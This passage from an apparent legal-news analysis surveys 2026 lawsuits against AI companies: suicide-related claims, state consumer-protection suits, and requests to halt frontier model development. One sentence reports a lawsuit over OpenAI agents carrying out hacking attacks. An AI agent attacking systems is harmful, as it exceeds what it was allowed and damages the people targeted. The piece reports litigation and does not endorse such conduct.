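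The causation problem is very painful for these families because many things can contribute to a suicide. However, they usually have records of the chatbot conversations, a kind of evidence that victims of other AI accidents may lack.

State governments have relied more on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight other states did so on 14 October. They mainly accuse the company of claiming without good grounds that its products were safe, so they do not have to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states say in their complaints that OpenAI did not fulfil a pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research. If a court accepts this argument, general consumer law will have given a voluntary promise some legal force.

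In September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* that OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and that Anthropic regarded liability for autonomous AI as an unsettled legal question.

Some plaintiffs now want courts to restrict AI development itself. In September, Florida asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The eight states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

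On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). In their complaint, they quote the companies' own leaders on the danger of catastrophe. They argue that five practices are unlawful under California's Unfair Competition Law, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026).

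The nonprofits want a court order, not compensation, so they avoid the insolvency problem and do not have to wait for a disaster. But private plaintiffs can use the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. California's Supreme Court accepted in 2023 that an organisation can meet this test by diverting staff time to fight the practice it is suing over. The nonprofits must also persuade a judge that developing frontier AI is unlawful or unfair when no legislature has banned it. The companies had not yet filed a response when Bot Mutiny described the case on 13 November, and no court had ruled on it.
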